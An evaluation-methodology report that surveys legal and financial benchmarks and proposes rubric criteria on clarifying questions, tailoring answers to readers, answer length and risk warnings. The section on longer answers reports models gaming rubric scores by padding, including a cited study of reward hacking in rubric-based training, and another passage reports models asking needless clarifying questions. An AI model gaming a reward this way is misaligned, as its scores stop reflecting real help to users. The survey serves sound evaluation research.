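In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) first measured what people leave out when they describe a legal case. They showed 16 undergraduates, half of them law students, the claims and facts of real Chinese civil cases for two minutes each. The students then described each case from memory to a legal assistant, as if they were the plaintiff. The outcome of each case depended on two details. The law students included 86.6% of these details and the others 68.1%, though the others' messages were almost as long. Of the messages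 from students without legal training, 44% lacked at least one of the two details.

Zhang and colleagues then gave incomplete messages to three models and classified the replies:

| Reply | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the information is inadequate | 7.3% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| Gives advice for different scenarios | 31.7% | 34.7% | 27.4% |
| Gives general advice that ignores the gap | 19.7% | 25.1% | 32.0% |
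| Predicts the verdict anyway | 41.3% | 34.4% | 36.3% |

The low figures in the first row understate how often the models dealt with the missing facts, because setting out scenarios is also a good response under PRBench's definition. Adding the first two rows gives 39.0% for GPT-5.4, 40.5% for GLM-5 and 31.6% for Kimi-K2.5. The models still ignored the missing facts in most of their replies.

One message came from a farmer whose neighbour's sheep had eaten some crops. The farmer took a sheep in retaliation, and the two neighbours signed a document after the police mediated. The neighbour later took 500 bundles of the farmer's cornstalks. The farmer asked about suing for their value, and Kimi-K2.5 replied that this was absolutely possible. It didn't ask what the document said, although the farmer might have agreed in it to give up the cornstalks.

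Models may detect ambiguity without mentioning it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified about 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked the questions, even the models that sought clarification most often did so in only about 5% of replies to ambiguous questions.

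The models were worse at recognising clear questions, which they often called ambiguous, so some of their apparent skill may just be a tendency to label everything ambiguous. Giving them relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask for clarification even less often. That could be a problem for legal tools that search for sources before answering, because finding the right statute doesn't reveal which facts the client left out. But the models were older, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the questions weren't about law.

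Su and Cardie suggest that training teaches models to hide their doubts because human raters reward replies that seem helpful. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models hold back from a single confident answer when they should. For unclear requests, it accepts either a clarifying question or an answer that covers several perspectives. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites the benchmark's finding that training models to reason reduced their ability to hold back appropriately by 24% on average.

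Telling models to ask for missing facts can lead them to ask when they already have enough information. In the main LexPilot test, ten newer models received 432 complete consultations and 432 versions without the decisive facts. They were told to predict the verdict if the facts were clear and otherwise to ask a question. Most models were better at recognising the incomplete consultations than the complete ones, so they tended to ask unnecessary questions. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average F1 score of 0.72 out of 1 across the two types of consultation.

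Zhang and colleagues defend this bias because a needless question does less harm than a premature legal judgement. That seems right for a single question, but a tool that keeps asking may drive users away before it helps them. The test may also overstate the models' ability. Each incomplete consultation was made by removing important facts from a complete one, so a model might partly be reacting to how much detail it sees, the weakness that *When to Stop Asking* identified in medicine. A harder test would include long consultations that lack one decisive fact and short ones that contain every important fact.

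### Does asking lead to a better answer?

PRBench grades only one reply, so it can't show whether a clarifying question would have helped. Even in the multi-turn tasks, one of three open-source models wrote the earlier assistant turns, so the model under test continues a conversation in which another model did or didn't ask questions.

This puts models that ask first at a disadvantage. A model that only asks a question might earn 6 points under a rubric that gives 20 for advice that depends on the answer, which a model could earn by guessing correctly. In a single-reply benchmark, the safest response is usually to ask the question and give a provisional answer. That works for the dismissed employee but less well for a 20-page contract, where a wrong assumption on page one could spoil the rest.

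LexPilot measures how asking questions affects a model's predictions of court verdicts. Three models predicted whether the court had upheld, partly upheld or dismissed each claim. They were tested without any questions, after questions that recovered the missing facts, and after questions that didn't. Zhang and colleagues compared the predictions with the real verdicts using weighted kappa, which penalises confusing "upheld" with "dismissed" more heavily than smaller mistakes.

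| Model | No question | Question misses the facts | Question recovers the facts | Complete consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.386 | 0.557 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.373 | 0.532 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.303 | 0.488 | 0.592 |

All three models did better with a well-aimed question than with no question, and worse with a badly aimed one. A criterion worded only as "Asks a clarifying question" would give both questions the same credit, so the criterion has to name the missing fact. For the farmer, it could be "Asks what the document signed after the police mediation said about the cornstalks".

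Models don't reliably find the right question by themselves. When Zhang and colleagues required them to ask, Claude Opus 5 produced at least one useful question in two attempts for 74% of the incomplete consultations, the highest rate of the ten models. The three models in the table did worst when the missing facts concerned an amount of money, which is a concern for finance. When all ten models could ask questions freely for up to three rounds, their predictions improved by only 0.041 on average, and two models got slightly worse.

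Even with complete facts, the best score was 0.646. Some of the remaining gap probably can't be closed, because judges can disagree about the same facts, and some comes from the models' mistakes about the law. The experiment doesn't separate the two.

In LexPilot, another language model answered the questions in the conversation, and it was more cooperative than real clients are. In a check on 72 cases, it gave correct and sufficient answers to 94.4% of direct questions and 91.7% of indirect ones.

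In *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 26 models interviewed simulated clients in 461 Chinese and US cases, with up to ten turns per interview, and then wrote a legal memo. Some clients cooperated, while others deferred to the lawyer, said little or argued. The models did worse with the deferential and reluctant clients, who most needed help working out what to say.

The strongest model, GPT-5.5, covered 84% of the facts but asked only 58% of the questions that experts considered necessary. GLM-5.1 covered 77% of the facts and asked 36% of the questions. A memo can contain most of the facts because the client volunteered them, so a rubric that checks only the memo will miss poor questioning.

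The clients in DLawBench also believed things that the court later rejected or qualified, and some models based their advice on those beliefs without testing them. PRBench's definition mentions incomplete and ambiguous information but not information that is clear but wrong. An expert can write a criterion for such errors, such as "Asks what evidence supports the client's claim that the other side agreed to cancel the contract". If the model can give only one reply, the criterion could instead require it to say that its advice depends on the client being able to prove that claim.

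## Practical usefulness and fitting the answer to the reader

A client who learns that a claim depends on evidence still needs to know which documents to collect and what to do with them. PRBench scores this help under Practical Utility, which Akyürek and colleagues define as concrete guidance the reader can act on, such as next steps, strategies, checklists or examples. The definition adds "as needed" because some questions don't require a plan. An employee who asks whether an employer must give written reasons for a dismissal needs a yes and perhaps a sentence on how to request them.

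Comments that go beyond the main question belong under Supplemental Insight instead. In the New Hampshire wiretapping rubric, an answer earns 3 points for Practical Utility if it suggests taking the arguments to the prosecutor before filing a motion, because that is a step towards getting the charge dismissed. A comment about what would increase any civil rights damages earns 3 points for Supplemental Insight, because the lawyer asked only how to defend the charge.

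The distinction is harder to make when the user asks for a plan. The treasurer in the liquidity question wanted warning signs and exact steps, so most of that rubric's points count under Practical Utility. Averaging Practical Utility scores across the liquidity and wiretapping rubrics gives a number that is hard to interpret, because the dimension measures whether the model answered the question at all in the first and a small extra in the second.

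### When the client asks for the wrong thing

Suppose a software company in California asks for a clause that stops its engineers from joining a competitor for two years after they leave. The company doesn't ask about the California statute that makes such clauses void, or the one that makes it unlawful for an employer to include them in an employment contract.

On a literal reading, the main question is how to draft the clause, and the statutes are supplemental. An expert who scored the answer that way might give most of the points for defining the two years and the list of competitors, and 3 points for mentioning that the clause is void, so a polished but useless clause would score well.

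A better test is what happens if the answer leaves the point out. If the client still gets something that works, the point is supplemental. If the client gets something that fails, it is part of the answer. PRBench's definitions blur this a little, because in finance Supplemental Insight includes information "needed for a reliable answer". For the engineers' contracts, the criteria could be:

| Criterion | Dimension | Weight |
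|---|---|---|
| States that California law makes the clause void | Legal Accuracy | +10 |
| Offers a confidentiality clause to protect the company's trade secrets instead | Practical Utility | +6 |
| Suggests checking existing contracts for similar clauses | Supplemental Insight | +2 |
| Supplies a non-compete clause for the company to use | Practical Utility | -10 |

An answer that only drafts the clause scores -10 / 18 = -0.56. One that explains the problem and offers the confidentiality clause scores 16 / 18 = 0.89, even though it does not supply what the company requested.

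### Do models notice the real problem?

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tests whether models notice such problems without a hint. Its 223 workplace tasks cover areas such as acquisitions, contract negotiations and pay, and 185 come from real incidents. The model receives the documents and a request for a piece of work, such as an assessment for a committee. Maloo rewrote files that gave the answer away, including a contract summary that called some terms "surprisingly loose". Every model can run code, so failures are unlikely to be just arithmetic errors.

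In one task, a company is about to announce a price rise that takes effect in 60 days. Every model drafted a professional email to customers, but no response accounted for the possibility that customers might stock up at the old price during the 60 days, or that sales staff might rush through renewals to hit their targets.

Each rubric has five mandatory criteria, five "good-to-have" criteria and five "ideal" ones. An answer that misses any mandatory criterion scores zero. Otherwise:

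score = 0.40 + 0.35 × (share of good-to-have criteria met) + 0.25 × (share of ideal criteria met)

Many mandatory criteria describe a mistake the answer must avoid. One task asks for a performance improvement plan for a talented but disruptive engineer. The files show that the engineer once sued a former employer and is the sole owner of three critical systems with little documentation. Maloo reasons that the plan may end up as evidence in court. Its goals must therefore depend on the engineer alone, because the engineer could blame colleagues if a shared goal were missed. The plan must also require documentation of the systems and avoid feedback from colleagues, which the engineer could call biased. Every leading model wrote a conventional plan and scored zero.

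| Model | Tasks passed | Mean score, all tasks | Mean score, passed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27.9% | 22.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.1% | 17.7% | 84.1% |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 20.4% | 16.8% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.7% | 12.0% | 76.6% |

The last column varies little, so these models differ mainly in how often they identify the problem. More reasoning didn't obviously help, since GPT-5.4 passed only 12.8% of the tasks at its "xHigh" setting. Claude Opus 4.6 still met about 60% of the good-to-have criteria on the tasks it failed, so an ordinary weighted rubric would have given it considerable credit for well-presented work on the wrong problem.

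The low pass rates partly reflect strict scoring, though. A model that met each mandatory criterion 80% of the time would pass only about a third of the tasks if its misses were independent (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Some misses could also be reasonable disagreements. Practitioners checked that the scenarios were realistic, but Maloo made the final choice of criteria, and another employment lawyer might accept some feedback from colleagues. There are no human scores for comparison.

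Maloo argues that the models know the relevant ideas but fail to apply them unprompted. That is plausible, but Maloo didn't rerun the tasks with a hint, which would show how many failures come from not noticing the problem and how many from being unable to solve it. The models tested are also a generation old.

### A clear plan with the wrong deadline

Practical advice that contains a mistake can do more harm than vague advice. Suppose a US federal court enters judgment on 1 June 2026 in a civil case between two companies. The losing company usually has 30 days to file a notice of appeal, so its deadline is 1 July. A model assumes the 60-day period that applies when the federal government is a party and gives the company a clear schedule that ends with filing on 20 July.

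| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 1 July as the last day to file the notice of appeal | +10 | No |
| Gives a date for each step before filing | +6 | Yes |
| Lists the documents and the fee needed to file | +4 | Yes |

This answer scores 10 / 20 = 0.50, yet a company that follows the schedule will probably lose its right to appeal. The schedule should earn its 6 points only if the deadline is right. The list of documents is still correct, so it keeps its 4 points, and the score falls to 4 / 20 = 0.20.

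This is stricter than the scoring of Birch Foods' share price, where the model kept points for steps that followed correctly from an early mistake. Those criteria tested whether the model could calculate, and an analyst could see the mistake and fix it. Practical Utility is about what happens to someone who follows the advice, and a wrong deadline is more likely to go unchecked in a schedule that is presented confidently.

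### Where tailoring belongs

A plan is also useless to a reader who can't follow it. PRBench has questions from both experts and lay people, and it counts tailoring the answer to the user as part of Instruction Following. In finance, this includes the user's role, location, personal situation and branch of finance, such as investment banking.

Under LexRubric's consensus standard on communication, a good answer adjusts its terminology, depth of explanation and practical guidance to the user. For scoring, Chen and colleagues put "user-matched technical depth" under Clarity & Structure, together with organisation and wording.

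PRBench's decision to put fit to the reader under Instruction Following has a clear advantage, because a lay reader often needs different content as well as simpler words, and that category can include both. If fit were judged under Clarity & Structure, an expert might reward a plain style and forget that a lay reader also needs to know, for example, which form to fill in.

But both placements combine tailoring with things that models already do well. The 14 strongest models in LexRubric score between 86% and 95% on Clarity & Structure, far above their scores on Legal Accuracy. Scale AI called the models in its launch comparison "exceptionally strong" at following instructions. A model could therefore lose few points for answers that lay readers can't understand, as long as the answers are well organised and follow every explicit instruction. In PRBench's published liquidity rubric, the only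 Instruction Following criterion requires the answer to define a point of failure, which has nothing to do with who is reading.

Evaluators could measure how well answers fit the reader without adding a dimension, by marking each criterion that depends on the reader and reporting a separate score for those criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, takes a simpler approach and labels each case by audience, with 1,496 for professionals and 1,004 for lay people. Evaluators can then compare a model's scores for the two groups, but a gap might only mean that one group has harder cases. Asking the same question twice, once as a professional and once as a lay person, would be a fairer test.

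### One loan, two readers

In this invented example, two people ask about the same loan:

- **Finance director:** "We have a $100,000 interest-only term loan at 6% with a year to run and a 2% prepayment fee. Surplus cash earns 3%. Should we prepay?"
- **Borrower:** "I owe the bank $100,000 and pay 6% interest on it. I have to pay it all back in a year, but they want 2% if I do it now. My savings only get 3%. Should I just pay it off?"

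Paying now avoids $6,000 of interest. It costs $2,000 in fees and about $3,000 in lost interest on the cash, so either reader would be about $1,000 better off before tax.

| Criterion | Finance director | Borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Calculates a saving of about $1,000 | +8 | +8 |
| Advises getting a written payoff figure from the lender first | +3 | +3 |
| Checks that the company could still meet its cash needs and the conditions of its other loans | +5 | – |
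| Asks whether the borrower would have enough savings left for an emergency | – | +6 |
| Explains what an early repayment fee is | -2 | +3 |
| Explains how to record the fee in the accounts | +3 | -2 |

The first two criteria stay the same for both readers, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on who is asking, and the last two reverse. Both readers also need to know whether they can spare the cash, but that criterion changes because a company and a household run out of money in different ways.

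An answer that meets all the finance director's positive criteria and avoids the negative one scores 19 / 19 = 1. The same answer sent to the borrower scores (8 + 3 - 2) / 20 = 0.45.

The penalty for explaining the fee to the finance director is small because an expert can skip an unnecessary definition in a second or two. But a borrower who doesn't know that emergency savings matter here won't know that anything is missing. Rubrics should usually deduct more points for omissions in answers to lay readers than for extra explanation in answers to experts.

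Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, found that such omissions can change whether advice is safe. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions about money and health. An LLM judge then scored each answer for safety, once with no information about the user and once with a user profile written by a finance or health professional. The answers scored about 5 out of 7 without a profile, but only about 3 with profiles of the most vulnerable users, such as people with low incomes, heavy debts and little support.

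The judge's scores are exploratory, since Kempermann and colleagues didn't validate them against experts' ratings. The models also can't fairly be blamed for ignoring profiles they never saw. But in a second experiment, adding the facts that users said they would disclose, or those that professionals considered most relevant, did not fully close the gap. This supports a criterion that rewards asking the borrower about other savings, which the borrower may not think to mention.

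### Guessing who is asking

The borrower's wording is a clue to their expertise, but it can mislead. A novice might paste a sentence about "prepayment" and "make-whole amounts" from the bank's letter, while a finance director might type a casual question on a phone.

Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, tested how consistently GPT-4o could judge a user's expertise from a single question. The model rated each asker on a five-step scale from novice to expert, or answered "unknown", five times per question. Agreement between the five runs was only 0.41 on one set of questions and 0.31 on another, where 1 would be perfect. On the second set, it answered "unknown" 83% of the time, which is arguably the right answer, because the questions came from academic tests instead of real conversations and contained few personal clues.

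Cao and Huang built a system that asks the user about 1.2 questions on average before answering, and asking nearly tripled the accuracy of the estimates. But the users were simulated, and a real finance director may not want to answer questions before getting an answer.

Rubric writers can avoid some of this by making the reader's role clear in the question. If they leave it unclear on purpose, a fair rubric should accept an answer that serves both readers, for example one that starts with the $1,000 saving in plain words and puts the accounting at the end. It shouldn't penalise definitions, because the model couldn't know whether the reader needed them.

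### Do models adapt in the right direction?

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026) found that models often gave self-described experts less information than novices. The researchers asked six models how to stop smoking in the voices of twelve people who differed in age, smoking history and claimed expertise. They then used software to check each answer for seven kinds of fact, such as withdrawal symptoms and prescription medicines.

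Five of the six models gave fewer kinds of fact to people who claimed expertise, while GPT-5.5 gave them slightly more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, with an average of 4.2 for novices and 2.7 for experts. In one answer to a self-described lung specialist who smoked, it covered two of the seven kinds of fact and mostly discussed the shame that doctors who smoke can feel.

The problem for novices was that all six models referred them to a doctor or another authority more often than they referred experts. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 69% of its answers to novices and 26% of its answers to experts. A legal equivalent would be telling a tenant to see a lawyer while telling a landlord what the statute says.

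Yousefi and colleagues also tried a prompt that sets a "factual floor", a list of facts that every reader should get when relevant, but lets the model vary tone and vocabulary. The prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's average from 3.7 kinds of fact to 5.1, but Grok 4.3's fell from 6.1 to 5.5 as its answers became much shorter. So a developer can't assume that a prompt that helps one model will help another.

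The experts in this study also had different jobs and smoking histories from the novices, so expertise may not explain the whole gap. Counting phrases is also crude, since a specialist may not need a reminder that nicotine causes withdrawal. But specialists can forget to use what they know, and a finance director could easily forget to ask the lender for a written payoff figure.

The first two rows of the loan table turn the factual floor into rubric items, but that floor has to follow the rules that apply to each reader. In the smoking study, GPT-5.5 named prescription medicines in 22% of its answers to teenagers and 88% of its answers to people aged 40 or 68. Some of that difference is defensible, because US guidance doesn't recommend those medicines for teenagers. Similarly, a consumer may have a legal right to repay a loan early when a company does not, so a rubric that required the same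 statement of law for both would be wrong for one of them.

Models also have trouble controlling how technical their writing is. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) tested five models on writing scientific answers at several levels, from simple to complex. The models reliably made the language more complex when moving up from the simplest levels, but near the top of the scale most of them did so at a rate close to chance. This suggests they can write for a layperson or for someone with some background, but may not distinguish a junior analyst from a finance director.

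### Why longer answers tend to score higher

Without information about the reader, a model can try to cover everything. This often raises its score, because each extra paragraph might meet another positive criterion and, like a needless caveat, usually loses no points. Supplemental Insight strengthens this incentive by giving points for unrequested material.

The effect is clearest when developers train a model on rubric scores. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model whose answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer answers met more of the criteria that required something to be present, but length had almost no relationship with criteria that required something to be absent. These correlations don't prove that the rubrics caused the growth, but they are consistent with rubrics rewarding the model for adding material. Longer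 answers also contain more claims that could be wrong.

Among finished models, longer answers do not necessarily score higher. On PRBench's finance questions, Kimi K2 Thinking gave much shorter answers than Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT OSS 120B and Grok 4 Fast Reasoning but scored about the same. It was also among the top three models for Supplemental Insight, so a short answer can still include useful extras. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT OSS 120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the longest answers, nearly twice as long as the best ones. Akyürek and colleagues measured length by counting only letters and digits, because formatting marks would have inflated some totals.

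Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found a similar pattern in 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese exams. Among answers to the same question, longer ones scored higher, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7, but the models that wrote more did not score higher overall. The judge is probably rewarding coverage, since a longer answer often includes more of what the question requires. That is reassuring about the judge, at least when it has an official answer to work from, but a reader still has to find the one relevant paragraph in a 3,000-word answer.

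### Penalising padding

The most precise way to discourage irrelevant material is to write a negative criterion for a specific irrelevant point. The New Hampshire rubric treats a mention of stock pretrial defences, such as the right to a speedy trial or the statute of limitations, as "critically detrimental", which deducts 8 to 10 points. Nothing in the question suggests a delay, so a list of standard defences would waste the lawyer's time. The penalty still seems too high, because it is as large as the reward for the strongest arguments in the case, and a lawyer could cross out the irrelevant lines. Under PRBench's own scale, an irrelevant tangent should lose 1 to 3 points.

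A criterion for wordiness is easier to apply if it sets a measurable limit, such as "takes more than 200 words to say whether to repay the loan", and software can count the words. The instructions to LexRubric's judge include a more general example, "the expression is verbose", but two judges could easily disagree about what counts as verbose. A general criterion can, however, cover irrelevant material that experts didn't predict.

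Another approach is to adjust the whole score for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) sets out the formula for HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark from OpenAI:

adjusted score = score - 0.0000294 × (length in characters - 2,000)

Each extra 1,000 characters lowers the score by about 3 percentage points. KMed-31B, a medical model, averages about 4,400 characters and loses about 7 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol averages about 3,100 and loses about 3. The penalty is large enough to separate two closely matched models, but meeting a few more criteria can still outweigh it.

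The formula also rewards short answers. A blank answer gets 0.0000294 × 2,000, or about 0.06. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes a similar adjustment but keeps any answer with a safety-critical error at zero, so it can't gain points by being short. It also sets the neutral length at the median for each task level instead of using 2,000 characters for all tasks.

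A model pressed to be brief can leave out content the reader needs. *MDIA* (2026) reports scores for 525 HealthBench Professional answers by a system of several AI agents. Answers under 2,000 characters scored worst, at 0.47, because they left out required content. Those of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from that of question difficulty, so it can't establish an ideal length. The developers had more success instructing the system to cut introductions and filler but never doses, time limits or warning signs. In one version, this reduced the average answer from 4,383 to 2,789 characters.

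A yes-or-no question about written reasons needs a shorter answer than a request for a bank's liquidity plan. LexRubric's standard on response depth separates questions that need a concise answer from those that need detailed analysis. Its experts also wrote a reference answer for every question, which could serve as a guide to length. For example, an evaluator could deduct points only when an answer exceeds twice the reference length, and give no bonus for shorter answers. The borrower's reference answer would need to be written for a borrower, because one written for a finance director would be too short to explain the fee.

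## Disclosure of risk and limits

A model that shortens its answers can easily cut a warning the reader needed. PRBench and LexRubric both have dimensions that cover warnings, but they define them differently, and PRBench's own definitions differ between finance and law.

In finance, Risk & Regulatory Disclosure covers the financial and compliance risks of the user's request or of the methods in the answer. In law, Risk & Ethical Disclosure covers flagging limitations, adding disclaimers "where necessary", avoiding misleading or unsafe advice, and following the rules against practising law without a licence. LexRubric's Ethics & Safety covers unsafe, misleading, unlawful or overconfident advice, and under one of its consensus standards, a model should refuse some requests.

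### Four duties under similar labels

Suppose a teacher in the US with $20,000 in savings wants to borrow $80,000 from a bank at 8% interest, invest all $100,000 in a stock fund for a year, and then repay the loan. To get the loan, the teacher plans to tell the bank that the money is for home repairs, and asks a model to write the explanation.

| Duty | What a good answer tells the teacher | PRBench finance | PRBench law | LexRubric |
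|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn of risks in the client's plan | A 20% fall would wipe out the savings and leave a debt | Yes | Only as "unsafe advice" | Under Completeness |
| State the limits of the answer | The figures leave out tax | No | Yes | Only as "overconfident" advice |
| State the limits of the adviser's role | The model is not a licensed adviser | No | Yes | No |
| Refuse | It will not write a false explanation for the bank | No | Only as "unsafe advice" | Yes |

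A model could be good at one of these and bad at another. LexRubric counts coverage of risks under Completeness, so an answer could describe every danger in a client's plan without earning a point for Ethics & Safety. Harmful advice can also be penalized outside Ethics & Safety. In LexRubric's question about a former friend's alleged loan, an answer loses 6 points under Reasoning & Logic if it advises the user to admit that the money was a loan in return for easier terms, which could lose the case.

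The finance definition usefully includes risks that come from the answer itself. If the teacher had asked only how to invest $20,000 and the model had suggested borrowing, the model would have introduced the risk, and an expert could reasonably deduct more points for a missing warning.

PRBench's liquidity rubric has one criterion under Risk & Regulatory Disclosure. It gives 6 points to an answer that mentions at least two of four deadlines, such as the closing time of the central bank's payment system. The criterion is specific to the treasurer's problem, but an answer can earn the 6 points without explaining what happens if the bank misses a deadline.

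### Warnings about the client's plan

Professional rules describe in more detail what makes a warning fair. These rules bind firms and professionals, not a chatbot that someone consults alone, but rubric writers can borrow from them.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokers, and its rule *2210. Communications with the Public* requires balanced treatment of risks and potential benefits. A broker can't leave out a material fact if the omission would mislead, and can put information in a footnote only if this doesn't make the communication harder for an investor to understand. In its questions for firms, FINRA asks whether they balance specific claims about a product's benefits with the key risks of that product. This suggests the rubric criterion "Gives a possible loss in the same paragraph as any possible gain".

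Brokers often fail to disclose risks clearly and prominently. FINRA's *Communications with the Public* lists such failures, particularly for options, crypto assets and margin, which is money borrowed from a broker to invest. Firms that use generative AI to write to customers must follow the same rules.

CFA Institute's *Standard V(B) Communication with Clients and Prospective Clients* (2024) similarly requires investment professionals who are members to disclose significant risks and limitations of their investment process. Its guidance treats borrowing to invest as generally a significant risk that members must disclose. How significant other risks are depends on the client. A stock that makes up 90% of a client's investments needs a much stronger warning than one that makes up 2%.

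Members can tailor a disclosure to a sophisticated client but can't use the client's sophistication as a reason to leave it out. A rubric for a finance director's question should therefore still require the main risks, though the answer can state them more briefly.

In one of the CFA Institute's examples, an analyst wrote a report on a complex product designed to profit from falling interest rates. The report described the high returns possible if rates fell but not what would happen if they rose, and this omission broke the standard. A rubric for such a report could include "States what the client would lose if rates rose".

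Members have to disclose only the risks they know about, although missing a risk may be a sign of poor research. A judge can't apply that test of knowledge to a model, so a fair criterion should require the model to disclose only risks that a competent adviser could identify from the question.

Warning a customer about risk is sometimes not enough. eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, a Securities and Exchange Commission rule, requires brokers who make recommendations to consumers to understand the risks, rewards and costs of each recommendation. They must also have a reasonable basis to believe that it is in that customer's best interest, considering facts such as the customer's other investments, need for ready cash and tolerance for risk.

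This duty of care is separate from the broker's duty to disclose, so a warning doesn't make an unsuitable recommendation acceptable. According to the SEC's *Staff Bulletin*, the standards for brokers and investment advisers generally lead to similar results, so one criterion can cover both. For the teacher, that criterion could be "Advises against the plan because it puts all the teacher's savings at risk".

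#### Predictions of investment returns

FINRA's rule generally bars brokers from predicting how an investment will perform. Almazora (2026) reports in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* that the SEC approved an exception in October 2026 for projected performance and targeted returns. A firm that uses the exception must explain the assumptions, risks and limitations behind a projection. It must also limit the audience to investors who can evaluate the projection, which usually excludes the general public.

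A criterion that deducts points for any projected return is now too strict for a question from a pension fund, but it still suits the teacher's question. An answer to the teacher shouldn't predict that the fund will rise by 10%, but it can show what would happen if the fund rose or fell by 10%, because the rule already allowed hypothetical illustrations of the mathematics.

### A stock disclaimer and a specific warning

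After a year, the teacher owes the bank $86,400, including $6,400 of interest. Before tax and fees, the plan could turn out like this:

| Change in the fund | Value of the fund | Left after repaying the bank | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 10% | $110,000 | $23,600 | $3,600 gain |
| Down 10% | $90,000 | $3,600 | $16,400 loss |
| Down 20% | $80,000 | $6,400 still owed | $26,400 loss |

Without the loan, a 20% fall would cost the teacher $4,000. Compare two warnings:

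- **Stock disclaimer:** "All investments carry risk, and past performance does not guarantee future results. This is not financial advice."
- **Specific warning:** "If the fund falls by 20%, you will lose all your savings and still owe the bank $6,400."

The stock disclaimer is true, but it would be equally true in an answer about putting $500 into the same fund without a loan. It tells the teacher nothing about this plan. A criterion such as "Discloses the risks of the investment" might give both warnings full marks. These criteria separate them:

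| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States that borrowing increases the teacher's possible loss | +2 |
| Gives the loss for at least one fall in the fund. The correct loss is $6,400 plus $1,000 for each percentage point of the fall | +6 |
| States that the teacher could still owe money after selling the whole fund | +6 |
| States that the fund must rise by about 6.4% for the teacher to break even | +4 |
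| Gives a figure for a possible gain but none for a possible loss | -8 |

An answer that promises a possible gain of $3,600 and adds the stock disclaimer scores -8 / 18 = -0.44. One that says only that borrowing increases losses scores 2 / 18 = 0.11. An answer that meets all the positive criteria scores 1, with or without the disclaimer.

The second criterion includes the formula so that the judge can check a fall of any size. An answer that illustrates a 15% fall is as useful as one that illustrates a 20% fall, so it shouldn't lose points for using a different percentage.

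A judge can test for a stock disclaimer by checking whether the same sentence would fit in an answer to a different question. But two judges could disagree about how different that question has to be, so it is safer for the expert to name the risk in the criterion.

#### How a specific criterion can let in a stock disclaimer

LexRubric's rubric for the case of a car with three creditors shows how easily a disclosure requirement can go wrong. One Ethics & Safety criterion requires the answer to note that it relies on the given facts and to tell the user to check complete records "such as registration documents".

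The criterion is less specific than it looks, because Chen and colleagues tell the judge that an answer doesn't have to cover every example that follows "such as". An answer that includes "This is based on what you've told me, so check the full records" would probably pass, and a model could add that sentence to almost any legal answer. The criterion would be stricter if it read "Advises the user to check when the lender registered the mortgage".

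### Limits of the answer and of the adviser

Warnings about the answer itself can also be specific. The CFA Institute requires its members to separate fact from opinion. In one of its examples, an analyst estimates from drilling samples that a mining company has more than 500,000 ounces of gold, then recommends the shares "based on the fact" that the gold is there. The estimate may be sound, but presenting it as fact breaks the standard. A matching criterion would be "Describes the 500,000 ounces as an estimate from drilling samples".

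The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies existing ethics rules to US lawyers' use of generative AI. Lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, and must check its output as carefully as the tool and the task require. They must tell a client who asks whether they used AI, and must consult the client if the output will influence a significant decision, such as whether to settle.

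Under the opinion, a lawyer also needs a client's informed consent before putting the client's confidential information into a tool that learns from what users enter. A general clause in the engagement letter isn't enough, because the lawyer has to explain the particular risk. This suggests a criterion for responses to a lawyer who wants to upload a client's file: "Warns that the tool may reveal the client's information to other users". The opinion is about lawyers who use AI, so it doesn't settle what a chatbot should say when a member of the public asks for legal help.

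That makes one part of PRBench's legal definition hard to apply. US states generally restrict legal practice to licensed lawyers, and many treat applying the law to someone's particular facts as legal practice. Yet PRBench has a dimension that rewards applying the law to the facts, and non-experts ask many of its law questions. A model that followed the strictest reading of the licensing rules would lose most of the points in that dimension.

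A workable criterion can test whether the model misrepresents its role, for example "Claims to be the user's lawyer" (-8). It can also test whether the answer identifies a step that only a lawyer can take. The company with 30 days to appeal can't represent itself in a US federal court, and a reader may not know this, so a useful criterion would be "States that the company needs a lawyer for the appeal."

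The SEC requires brokers to tell retail customers in writing about fees, conflicts of interest, and any material limits on which investments the broker can recommend. A rubric could similarly deduct points if a fund company's chatbot recommends one of the company's own funds without disclosing the connection. But a benchmark can test this only if the question tells the model who operates it.

### Are general disclaimers worth any points?

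General disclaimers can cover risks that neither the model nor the expert thought of. They also suit facts that are the same for every user. A broker tells every retail customer that it is acting as a broker, and a chatbot could reasonably tell every new user that it isn't a lawyer. FINRA's rule also prescribes some standard wording. For example, an illustration of tax-deferred savings growth must say that the assumed return isn't guaranteed.

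The main objection to risk disclosures is that people may ignore them. Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010), in *Worthless Warnings?*, tested the disclaimer that the SEC requires in advertisements for funds with high past returns. The disclaimer didn't reduce people's willingness to invest or their expectations of future returns. A stronger warning that high returns generally don't last was much more effective.

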